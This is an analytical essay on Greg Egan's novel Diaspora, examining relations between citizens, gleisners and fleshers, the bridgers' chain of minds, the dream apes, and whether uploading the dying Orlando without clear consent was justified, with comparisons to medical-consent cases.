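Egan implies that the gleisners agreed long ago to leave the Earth to the fleshers, to avoid conflict. The Earth was worth far more to the fleshers than to the gleisners, because a gleisner's robot body can work on the Moon or an asteroid, where a flesher would need a spacesuit.

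Gleisners and citizens have less to compete for, but they have a lower opinion of each other. The gleisners think the citizens are self-absorbed. The citizens think the gleisners are childish for wanting to settle the galaxy, an ambition for "bacteria with spaceships", in the novel's phrase. A citizen who wants a new world can write one in software, using a tiny fraction of the energy and matter needed to settle a physical one.

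That argument will not persuade a gleisner, who wants the physical universe and regards a simulated one as no substitute, though it might persuade someone who wanted room or variety. The gleisners eventually send 63 ships towards the 21 nearest stars. Carter-Zimmerman's citizens also travel to the stars after the burst, but they do not want to settle anywhere.

### Watching the asteroid

As the citizens watch the gleisners deflect an asteroid in chapter 1, Inoshiro jokes about the fleshers dying in pain if the laser slips. Blanca replies, "And just three hundred millennia to try again." Blanca is right that a slip would hardly matter, but neither ve nor anyone else objects to the joke. When the orphan flies in front of the rock, the crowd laughs and cheers, and Inoshiro shouts, "You ruined everything!"

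This is better evidence of distance from the fleshers than of cruelty toward them. The evidence of cruelty is weak because Inoshiro is showing off to a smaller child, and few people could be solemn about a danger so far away. But when Inoshiro reassures the orphan that "we'd be all right" because Konishi has backups, "we" leaves out everyone on the surface. Nobody in the scene mentions a flesher by name or wonders whether the fleshers know what is going on above them.

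Most of what the orphan knows about fleshers comes from the library. It loses interest in a picture of a hungry flesher child holding up an empty bowl and heads back towards the lions. Yet citizens still remember their origins. They decorate their icons with hissing serpents or luminous smoke, but keep the two-legged shape of an ape.

The fleshers have more reason than the crowd to care about the laser. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The fleshers' safety therefore depends on the goodwill of people they hardly ever meet. Nobody in chapter 1 asks the fleshers' permission for the deflection, though it is hard to imagine them refusing.

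### What keeps them apart

Citizens cannot simply call fleshers. In a 2018 discussion on the forum of Orion's Arm (a shared science fiction setting partly inspired by *Diaspora*), one reader recalls that the polises and the fleshers have cut their communication networks off from each other after "abuses on both sides". The polises also keep the location of their hardware secret.

Even with a working connection, the difference in speed would make conversation hard. If a flesher paused for five seconds to choose a word, a citizen running at full speed would experience the pause as more than an hour. The flesher can't speed up, so the citizen has to do all the adjusting.

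To meet someone in person, a citizen has to use a robot body, which means having weight, walking, and possibly bumping into strangers. This is hard for citizens of Konishi, who avoid even simulated touch.

Fleshers also lack the tags by which citizens recognise each other. During the visit to Atlanta, Yatima has to remind verself that the people in front of ver are real. Ve has known since before ve was self-aware that the word "person" covers fleshers, but ve still expects every person to have a tag because ve has spent years among citizens.

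### The visit to Atlanta

Inoshiro, who is proud of being a delinquent, suggests going to Earth in two gleisner bodies that their owners abandoned long ago. Ve and Yatima load themselves into the robots and slow down to the speed of the people they will meet. They make this first trip as an adventure, twenty-one years before they return to warn of the burst.

They find a thriving town near the ruins of Atlanta, in a rainforest where the temperature reaches 45°C. According to a reader on the Orion's Arm forum, the plants move aside for anyone who gives off the right pheromones, and the residents are still adjusting their crops to feed a larger population. Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini host the visitors, and in chapter 3 Liana explains what the town is for.

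The fleshers first divided into statics and exuberants over whether to change at all. Liana says exuberants have made thousands of genetic changes since the Introdus. Many were practical, such as a new digestive system to suit a new diet. People who moved into the ocean also needed new instincts, because a land animal's reflexes would get them killed there.

Some exuberants then changed how they perceive and think as well. A few groups can grasp difficult ideas in genetics or meteorology as easily as a static grasps what a rock is. Others altered their minds just to see what would happen. Some of these peoples can now barely understand each other, even with translation software, and Liana says, "We're losing each other." Translation helps little when two peoples divide the world into different categories and care about different things.

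### A chain of four

The bridgers' founders came to Atlanta from Turin three centuries earlier, planning to close these gaps. They started with ordinary human brains and made small changes in every generation. Exuberant peoples usually change all their children in the same direction, but the bridgers vary theirs evenly, so that the children differ from their parents and increasingly from each other.

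Each bridger can talk easily with a circle of people whose minds are similar enough to their own. Because the bridgers spread themselves out, these circles overlap, and a message can pass from one to the next. Liana says any bridger can reach any other through at most four intermediaries.

Suppose, for example, that minds differ in only one respect, measured from 0 to 10, and that two people understand each other if they are no more than 2 points apart. Six bridgers could then cover the whole range.

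| Bridger | Position | Can talk directly to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B |
| B | 2 | A, C |
| C | 4 | B, D |
| D | 6 | C, E |
| E | 8 | D, F |
| F | 10 | E |

A and F would make no sense to each other, but a message can pass between them through B, C, D and E, the four intermediaries Liana mentions. If everyone lived at the ends of the range, say at 0 and 1 or at 9 and 10, each person would still have a neighbour to talk to, but no message could cross the middle.

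The example also shows how the scheme could fail. If C died, A and B would lose touch with everyone else, so the town needs several people at each position. If the next generation stretched the range to 12, the longest chain would need a fifth intermediary. Liana says that four is the limit "right now", so she may expect it to rise. If each handover preserved 90% of the meaning, the five handovers between A and F would preserve only 59%. The people at the two ends also have to trust the intermediaries, since they can't check what the person at the other end actually said.

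Bridging burdens the children, because nobody asks them whether they want minds that their parents do not quite share, and the town plans a role for them before they are born. Konishi's orphans also serve a purpose, but only until they become citizens, whereas a bridger may be a link in the chain for life. Bridger children do have advantages over orphans, because the changes to their minds are small, which lowers the risk, and every child should have neighbours who understand it.

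Orlando later adapts the method to talk to aliens. By then he is a citizen and can copy himself, so he makes a series of copies, each slightly stranger than the one before, until the last can understand the aliens. According to the wiki TV Tropes, messages pass up and down this line, with each copy translating for the next. Consent is clearer here than in Atlanta because every copy starts with Orlando's memory of deciding to do it. But the last copy may be so unlike him that his decision no more counts as its consent than a parent's would.

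### The dream apes

The ancestors of the dream apes, one of the exuberant peoples, altered their descendants' brains to remove the capacity for language. They apparently hoped to recover a kind of innocence and closeness to nature. Liana says the dream apes are still more intelligent than any other primate except humans, but they make few things and can no longer modify themselves even if they want to. She doubts that they understand where they came from, and calls the change "a deliberate renunciation of possibilities".

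The founders of the dream apes were entitled to give up speech themselves, just as a person can take a vow of silence or Inoshiro could seal vis own mind against argument. But they also made that choice for every later generation, without their consent. A dream ape cannot undo it, whereas a Konishi citizen could undo a temperament vis parents had chosen.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future". Adults can violate this right by closing off options, such as careers or religions, before the child is old enough to choose. One of his examples was a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish teenager who regrets this can still leave and study, whereas a dream ape lacks the language even to express regret.

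A defender of the founders might say that we are judging the dream apes by our own standards. Roden (2011), a philosopher who writes about posthumans, prefers to say that minds are altered rather than enhanced, because human and posthuman abilities may have no common measure. He imagines a technology that gives people new ways to think and communicate without language, ways for which we have no concept. Language would become almost useless to them, and they would lose an ability that defines our species.

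This would be a good defence if the founders had replaced language with something. Liana mentions no replacement, and the name "dream apes" isn't evidence of one. The dream apes may have a peace of mind that people with language lack, but they can't tell anyone about it. Their contentment wouldn't show that the founders chose well, because the change removed their means of objecting, as Inoshiro's did.

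Giving language back would raise the same problem. If a bridger could restore it to a dream ape's baby before birth, nobody could explain the offer to the parents, and the child would grow up unable to talk to its family. Still, the child could decide later whether to keep language, a decision it couldn't make if it had never had any. That is a reason to restore it, provided the child would also have speakers to live with.

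The bridgers' usual method would be worse, because building a chain to the dream apes would require them to produce a series of children with less and less language. The children closest to the dream apes would lose much of what the dream apes' founders took from their own descendants, and the bridgers would be doing this to them so that other people could send messages through them.

### Karpal changes sides

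Karpal, a gleisner astronomer living on the Moon, discovers that the neutron stars are about to collide. After the disaster he gives up his robot body, leaves gleisner society and joins Carter-Zimmerman. He wants to understand physics more deeply than he thinks a mind can while it still pictures everything in terms of a body.

Karpal's reason contradicts the gleisners' creed. He cares about the physical world as much as any of them, but he concludes that having a body makes it harder to understand. A human body provides experience of only three dimensions and moderate speeds, so physics that involves more dimensions may well be easier for someone who can redesign vis own senses.

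Karpal's consent to the move is hard to fault. He is an adult who already knows what it is like to be software, nobody is threatening him, and the move serves a goal of his own. Leaving a robot body also does not require taking apart a living brain. Yatima and Inoshiro have shown that a citizen can enter a gleisner body and come out again, so Karpal could presumably go back if he regretted the move. The main risk is that Carter-Zimmerman might change what he wants, but he could also change his mind about physics if he stayed on the Moon.

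### Is the novel unfair to the fleshers?

A TV Tropes contributor complains that the early chapters treat the conflict between citizens and fleshers so one-sidedly that Egan seems to want to be "the Ayn Rand of the transhumanists". In Rand's novels, the characters who share her philosophy are heroes and nearly everyone else is a fool or a parasite.

The charge has some merit. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Diaspora* points out that the main characters all come from a polis, so readers see the fleshers mostly through visitors' eyes. Most of the fleshers then die in a disaster that the citizens survive. SF Encyclopedia describes the victims as the minority who prefer to stay in flesh, which makes the disaster sound like a judgment on that preference. Karpal and Orlando both become citizens, but no major character gives up a polis for a life in flesh.

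Egan admitted to some of this. He told O'Keeffe that he wanted having a body to seem "very strange and limiting", and he told Pavón that a novelist has no duty to present every attitude to a subject in one book, and that readers who want opposing views can find them elsewhere. He also told Pavón that *Diaspora* shows "dangerous extremes in both directions", but he was talking about ignoring the physical world and neglecting abstract thought, which is a separate question from whether the book is fair to fleshers.

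The comparison with Rand fails because Egan does not make the fleshers fools or the citizens heroes. Liana understands her world's main problem better than the visitors do, and the bridgers are trying to solve it while Konishi's citizens do mathematics. When one reader on the Orion's Arm forum called the statics "quite low-tech and even luddite", another pointed out that the forest is engineered and that the fleshers the visitors meet no longer age. The first reader then agreed that they oppose only uploading, not technology in general. Konishi looks cold. LoPilato calls its connection to humanity "tenuous", and Inoshiro's joke about the laser becomes horrible in retrospect.

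Kara.Reviews also notes that the characters argue about flesh and software and about the perils of solipsism, so the citizens' way of life is challenged, though mostly by characters who are also software. Yatima leaves Konishi because it ignores the universe, and ve could object to that without thinking any better of flesh.

The plot is more biased against the fleshers than the characters are. A gamma-ray burst tests their greatest weakness, since flesh is easy to kill and has no backup. If Egan had instead invented a fault that spread through the polises' software and corrupted every backup, the fleshers would have been the survivors with a lesson to teach. The burst shows only that flesh is fragile, not that living in flesh is worse while it lasts. It doesn't count against having a body either, because the gleisners have bodies and survive.

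Another criticism is that the citizens neglect the fleshers and the novel hardly blames them for it. A forum reader thought the fleshers had spent centuries repairing a damaged planet without help from the polises, though this is partly guesswork because the book leaves that history vague. If it is true, the citizens might reply that they don't interfere with each other without consent either. But Konishi's rule only forbids changing people without their consent, and would have allowed the citizens to offer help and let the fleshers refuse it.

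### Equality at 800 to one

People inside the polises are equals in a way that no flesher society has managed. According to TV Tropes, every polis gives all its citizens the same computing resources. In *Permutation City*, by contrast, rich people upload themselves into fast machines while poorer people have to live very slowly on cheap ones, as the novelist Calum Chace recalls in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*. The polises have abolished this difference in speed among their own citizens, but a much larger one separates them from the fleshers.

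Suppose Atlanta and Konishi had to agree on something, and the rules gave each side a day to think. The citizens would experience that day as more than two years. If the rules instead gave each side one day of subjective time, the citizens would use theirs up in 108 seconds, but nothing would stop them from thinking while they waited for the fleshers.

The fairest rule would be for the citizens to slow down during the talks, as Yatima and Inoshiro do in Atlanta. But the fleshers could not check that nobody in Konishi was working on the problem at full speed. The gleisners would be easier to trust on this point, because they live at flesher speed all the time, on principle.

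Giving both peoples' interests equal weight is even harder to define. If a nuisance lasts one calendar day and bothers a flesher and a citizen equally in each moment they experience, the flesher endures one day of it and the citizen, running at full speed, endures 800. A judge who added up the discomfort would have to spare one citizen rather than 799 fleshers. Since there are also far more citizens, the fleshers would lose almost every such dispute. A judge who counted each person once would avoid that result, but only by treating 800 days of discomfort as no worse than one.

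Neither method suits every case. One vote per person makes sense in an election, because a vote gives someone a say and does not measure how much ve feels. But 800 days of pain are worse than one. A citizen, unlike a flesher, can usually escape a nuisance by slowing down or suspending verself until it stops. A judge could therefore count a citizen's extra days only when the citizen had no such way out, which would leave fleshers with a fair chance in most disputes.

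Trade would be harder to make fair. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), minds much faster than ours develop an economy that ordinary people cannot follow, and drive them out of the inner solar system. The citizens in *Diaspora* want almost nothing that the fleshers have, which is largely why nothing like that happens there. Because the citizens have so little interest in them, Inoshiro can joke about the fleshers' deaths, but the fleshers also don't have to bargain with people who can think for an hour between sentences.

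## Was it right to upload the dying?

Twenty-one years after the first visit to Atlanta, the gleisner astronomer Karpal notices something wrong with Lac G-1, a pair of neutron stars in the constellation Lacerta. Neutron stars are the collapsed cores of dead stars, heavier than the Sun but about as wide as a city. Two of them in orbit lose energy as gravitational waves and slowly spiral together, but this pair will collide millions of years earlier than expected. Karpal tracks them with a gravitational-wave detector on the Moon, and works out from irregularities in their orbit that the radiation from their collision will reach the Earth within four days.

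By the time Karpal sees the two neutron stars closing in, it is too late to prevent anything. Gravitational waves and gamma rays both travel at the speed of light, and even the nearest stars are light-years away, so the pair have already collided and the burst has nearly arrived. A citizen running at full speed still has almost nine subjective years to think about it, but the fleshers have only four days, and someone must spend part of that time convincing them.

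### Why the fleshers did not believe it

In chapter 5, Yatima and Inoshiro return to Earth and urge a conference of fleshers to take shelter or move into the polises. A diplomat for the statics stirs up fear that the visitors have come to trick or force everyone into the Introdus. According to Ellis, the fleshers respond with "derision and revulsion". Some fail to grasp in time how urgent the danger is.

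The diplomat may be paranoid, but the suspicion has some basis, because past abuses apparently led the two sides to cut their networks off from each other. The fleshers would have to trust a measurement that a gleisner made on the Moon, as well as the two citizens who brought the news. One of the remedies those two proposed was to turn everyone into citizens.

Yatima and Inoshiro might have done better to separate their advice to shelter underground from their offer of uploading. If the warning was false, a flesher who uploaded would have given up their body for nothing, a much greater loss than a week underground. Once the visitors had mentioned uploading, anyone who feared it had a reason to doubt the whole warning, including the advice to shelter. Even without the offer, though, a suspicious flesher might have wondered why two strangers wanted everyone in the cellars.

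Even a flesher who thought the visitors might be honest could reasonably turn them down. Suppose he gives the warning a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true, one person in ten will survive in a shelter. His chance of living if he stays is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%.

If he values life in a polis as much as life in flesh, he should upload only if he is more than 55% sure that the citizen who comes out will be him. Once he knows the warning is true, his chance of surviving in the shelter is 10%, so he needs to be only a little more than 10% sure. He could therefore refuse before he knows and accept afterwards without changing his mind about whether the citizen would be him.

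### What the Introdus does to a body

The Introdus nanomachines are about the size of viruses. They dismantle the body and chemically convert the brain into a crystalline computer, recording the brain's information as they go. A polis can then run the result as a citizen who remembers being the flesher.

A flesher who calls this death has a good argument. If the machines had recorded him without harming him, he would still be standing in Atlanta, waiting for the burst, while somebody in Konishi remembered his childhood. He would hardly feel that he had escaped. It is not obvious why dissolving his body at the same moment should turn that somebody into him. Lampadius, in *Immortality and Digital Rebirth in Science Fiction*, cites a 2018 discussion by Hopkins, who points out that a copy duplicates a person without necessarily continuing them. Hopkins concludes that copying "will not help you"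 if you hope to avoid dying.

Lampadius also describes the opposite view. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought it plausible that someone could one day telegraph a human being as a pattern of information. He considered rebuilding a person from the message no more radical than a butterfly's change in the pupa. But unlike a pupa, which produces one butterfly, the message could produce two people if an operator sent it to two addresses. Parfit answered that if someone's memories, intentions and character continue, that can be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the person does not strictly survive.

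How the Introdus works may help the citizens' case a little. If crystal replaces tissue piece by piece while the mind keeps running, the process looks more like replacing the planks of a ship than like copying. But the mind must still get from the crystal to the polis, and that step looks like copying.

Some fleshers would refuse uploading even if they were sure they would survive it. Lampadius notes that Yatima repeatedly meets people who regard their biological bodies, with the pain, disease and death that come with them, as essential to who they are and to a meaningful life.

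Lampadius compares Yatima to Moses and the Introdus to an exodus into a promised land of software. The comparison flatters the citizens, because the Israelites were slaves in a foreign country, while the fleshers were at home and did not want to leave.

### What happened to Orlando and Liana

The burst wrecks the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction. Many of the fleshers who survive the first days face slow suffocation, starvation or poisoning. Over the next few years, Yatima and others look for these survivors and offer to upload them. Kirkus Reviews describes the Earth as still dying in 3015, nearly twenty years later.

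A starving flesher who accepts such an offer has given real consent. The alternative is terrible, but the rescuers did not cause it, and people consent to surgery under similar pressure. The offer may still have been narrower than necessary. A civilisation that can move asteroids could presumably have built some sealed shelters in those years, and a flesher who wanted to remain biological would have preferred one. If the citizens offered only uploading because they could not see why anyone would want anything else, they are partly to blame for how little choice the fleshers had.

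Orlando's case is harder. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a short wiki page, reports that he is mortally wounded in the storm caused by the burst, and that Yatima then uses an Introdus on him. The page describes him as "killed-scanned". Liana dies. The accounts of the novel do not establish whether Orlando agreed or was still able to.

Ellis writes that the polis took in a few dying individuals "without their permission". He quotes the novel at length on Inoshiro's outlook, but quotes nothing to support this claim. The claim does not necessarily conflict with the offers to survivors, since Ellis is describing the immediate aftermath and the offers came over the following years. The accounts also differ on how many people were saved. Kirkus Reviews says that "only Orlando is saved", which is probably true of the characters a reader knows by then, but others were saved too.

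Neither Ellis nor Lampadius mentions a treaty or law against uploading people without their consent. The gleisners' old understanding with the fleshers seems to have concerned only territory. Konishi's ban on altering a mind without consent would not have stopped Yatima either, because the polis enforces it in the software that runs its citizens, and Orlando's brain was still biological.

If Ellis is right, the static diplomat was also partly right. The visitors uploaded people who had not agreed, though they had not come to Earth to upload anyone against their will. That could have led to more deaths later. A survivor hiding in the ruins who heard that citizens had dissolved the wounded without asking would have been less likely to come out and accept an offer.

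### How a doctor would judge it

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking if the treatment cannot safely wait, nobody authorized to speak for the patient is available, and they have no reason to think the patient would refuse. They presume consent because nearly everyone in that position would want to live.

Orlando was mortally wounded, so there was no time to wait. But Yatima could not assume that a flesher would want what most people want, because the fleshers were the minority who had stayed out of the polises. A reader on the Orion's Arm forum calls them philosophically opposed to uploading.

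The fleshers' earlier refusal to upload is weaker evidence than it seems of what they would want when dying. A healthy person who would never choose to have a leg amputated will usually agree to it if the leg has gangrene. Most fleshers had declined to give up a working body in a habitable world, but when Orlando lay dying, he was about to lose both. Someone who believes that uploading might be death has less to lose by trying it if they will otherwise certainly die within the hour.

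A clear refusal would change the case. In 1979 a doctor in Ontario gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. She was a Jehovah's Witness, and a nurse had found a signed card in her purse refusing blood under any circumstances. The transfusion may well have saved her life. She sued and was awarded 20,000 dollars, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990. Similarly, if a flesher had told Yatima that he would rather die than be uploaded, Yatima would have had no right to upload him after he was injured.

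But courts do not treat every earlier "no" as final. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of T, a pregnant woman who had refused a transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Hospital staff had led her to think she was unlikely to need one. When her life was in danger and she could no longer speak, the judges allowed doctors to give her blood. They held that she had been under her mother's influence and that her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed.

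Many of the refusals at the conference resemble T's. If a flesher refused because the diplomat had persuaded him that the warning was a trick, he had not said what he would want if it were true. Yatima could reasonably set that refusal aside once the burst had proved the warning right and the flesher could no longer answer. Ve could not do the same to the people Lampadius describes, who valued a life that ended in death, because their reasons applied just as much after the burst. None of the accounts records which group Orlando belonged to or what he had said at the conference.

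Doctors in an emergency also try to do no more than they have to before the patient can decide. The Introdus is irreversible in that it leaves no body to go back to, but it keeps more options open than letting someone die. An uploaded flesher could object as soon as he woke up, live in a robot body if he missed having one, or choose to die. This argument would not persuade someone who thought the citizen who woke up was a different person, since that person, and not the flesher, would be making the choice.

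Yatima could have been more cautious by keeping the record of Orlando's mind without running it. The polis could then have used an unthinking model, like the one Paolo later runs of himself in "Wang's Carpets", to predict whether Orlando would have agreed if someone had explained everything to him. If it predicted that he would have refused, nobody would have had to wake in a life he did not want. The model could have been wrong, and Orlando would still have lost his body, but he was about to lose that anyway.

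If Orlando agreed, Yatima did nothing wrong. If he could no longer answer and had never clearly refused, uploading him was a defensible guess. If he had refused knowing full well what was coming, Yatima should have let him die.

### Does Konishi follow its own rule?

In chapter 1, Egan describes a right to madness, under which nobody may help a suffering citizen without vis consent. If Yatima uploaded Orlando without asking, ve gave a flesher help that ve would not have been allowed to give a fellow citizen.

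The best defence of uploading the dying without permission is that Konishi's rule protects minds from being altered. Curing a mad citizen by force would change what ve thinks and wants. The Introdus is supposed to leave a flesher's thoughts and wishes as they were and change only what they run on. It also gives nobody lasting power over him, because he gets the same protection as every other citizen, and the people who uploaded him cannot alter his mind afterwards.

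This answer is incomplete because many fleshers do not agree that a person is only a mind. To someone who thinks of his body as part of himself, the Introdus is about as drastic an alteration as there could be. Konishi's citizens can hardly dismiss dissolving a real body as a technical detail when they treat even a simulated push as a violation of autonomy.

A citizen could also say that nobody in Konishi has to decide whether to rescue a mad friend, because the operating system makes it impossible. Yatima did have to decide about Orlando, perhaps in a few minutes, and Orlando would have died if Yatima had done nothing. This is a good reason not to blame Yatima much. It is a weaker defence of Konishi, whose founders had all the time they wanted and decided on behalf of every future citizen that the mad should go without help.

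Konishi's founders were guarding against anyone who might use a power to rescue people without consent as a way to control them, and the fleshers at the conference were afraid of much the same thing. The citizens they faced thought far faster than they did, had machines that could take them apart, and were sure that fleshers would be better off as software. A citizen who thinks this power is too dangerous to allow inside Konishi should be at least as worried when citizens use it on fleshers.

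One rule could cover both cases. Rescuers would respect any refusal the person had understood. Without one, they would do only what was needed to keep the person's options open, and ask as soon as the person could answer. Under that rule, Yatima could have uploaded an unconscious Orlando. But the rule would also let someone pause a citizen who had gone mad without leaving instructions, which Konishi's founders ruled out. So unless Orlando agreed to be uploaded, the novel seems to hold citizens and fleshers to different standards.

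### Orlando's second life

Orlando does well as a citizen. He creates a son, Paolo, and joins the expedition to the stars, where he uses his training as a bridger to make the first real contact with an alien intelligence. LoPilato describes a scene in which Orlando alters his perception to take in five visual dimensions and sees stars below the horizon. No bridger in Atlanta could have done that, even though the town freely redesigned its children's brains.

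Orlando does not seem to have put the burst behind him. *Diaspora*'s blurb suggests that Yatima is searching for a world without "acts of God", but *Diaspora, Greg Egan* (2014), a reader's review, objects that if anyone is looking for such a world, it is Orlando. The reviewer adds that even this does not do justice to anyone's motives. Still, such a search would be understandable in a man who had lost Liana and most of the people he knew in a disaster that, according to accepted physics, could not happen yet.

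His later life is some evidence that uploading him was good for him, and it suggests that other dying fleshers might also come to be glad of it. But it is poor evidence that he agreed, since someone who builds a good life after a rescue may still think the rescuers had no right to do it.

In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and left Cowart blind and severely burned. He begged his doctors to let him die, but they treated him over his objections for more than a year. He later married, became a lawyer and said he was glad to be alive, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors should have respected his refusal.

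Even if Orlando said that Yatima had done the right thing, there would be reasons for caution. He would be speaking after years as a citizen, and perhaps after modifying himself, much as Paul's vampires recommend being a vampire. And if the fleshers who hated being uploaded chose to die soon afterwards, anyone who asked a century later would hear only from the satisfied ones.

Paolo complicates Orlando's judgment further. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has argued that when we love someone, we can be unable to regret the events that brought them into our lives, even events we know were wrong. Orlando would never have had this son if he had died in Atlanta, so he might be unable to regret that Yatima uploaded him, whether or not he had consented.
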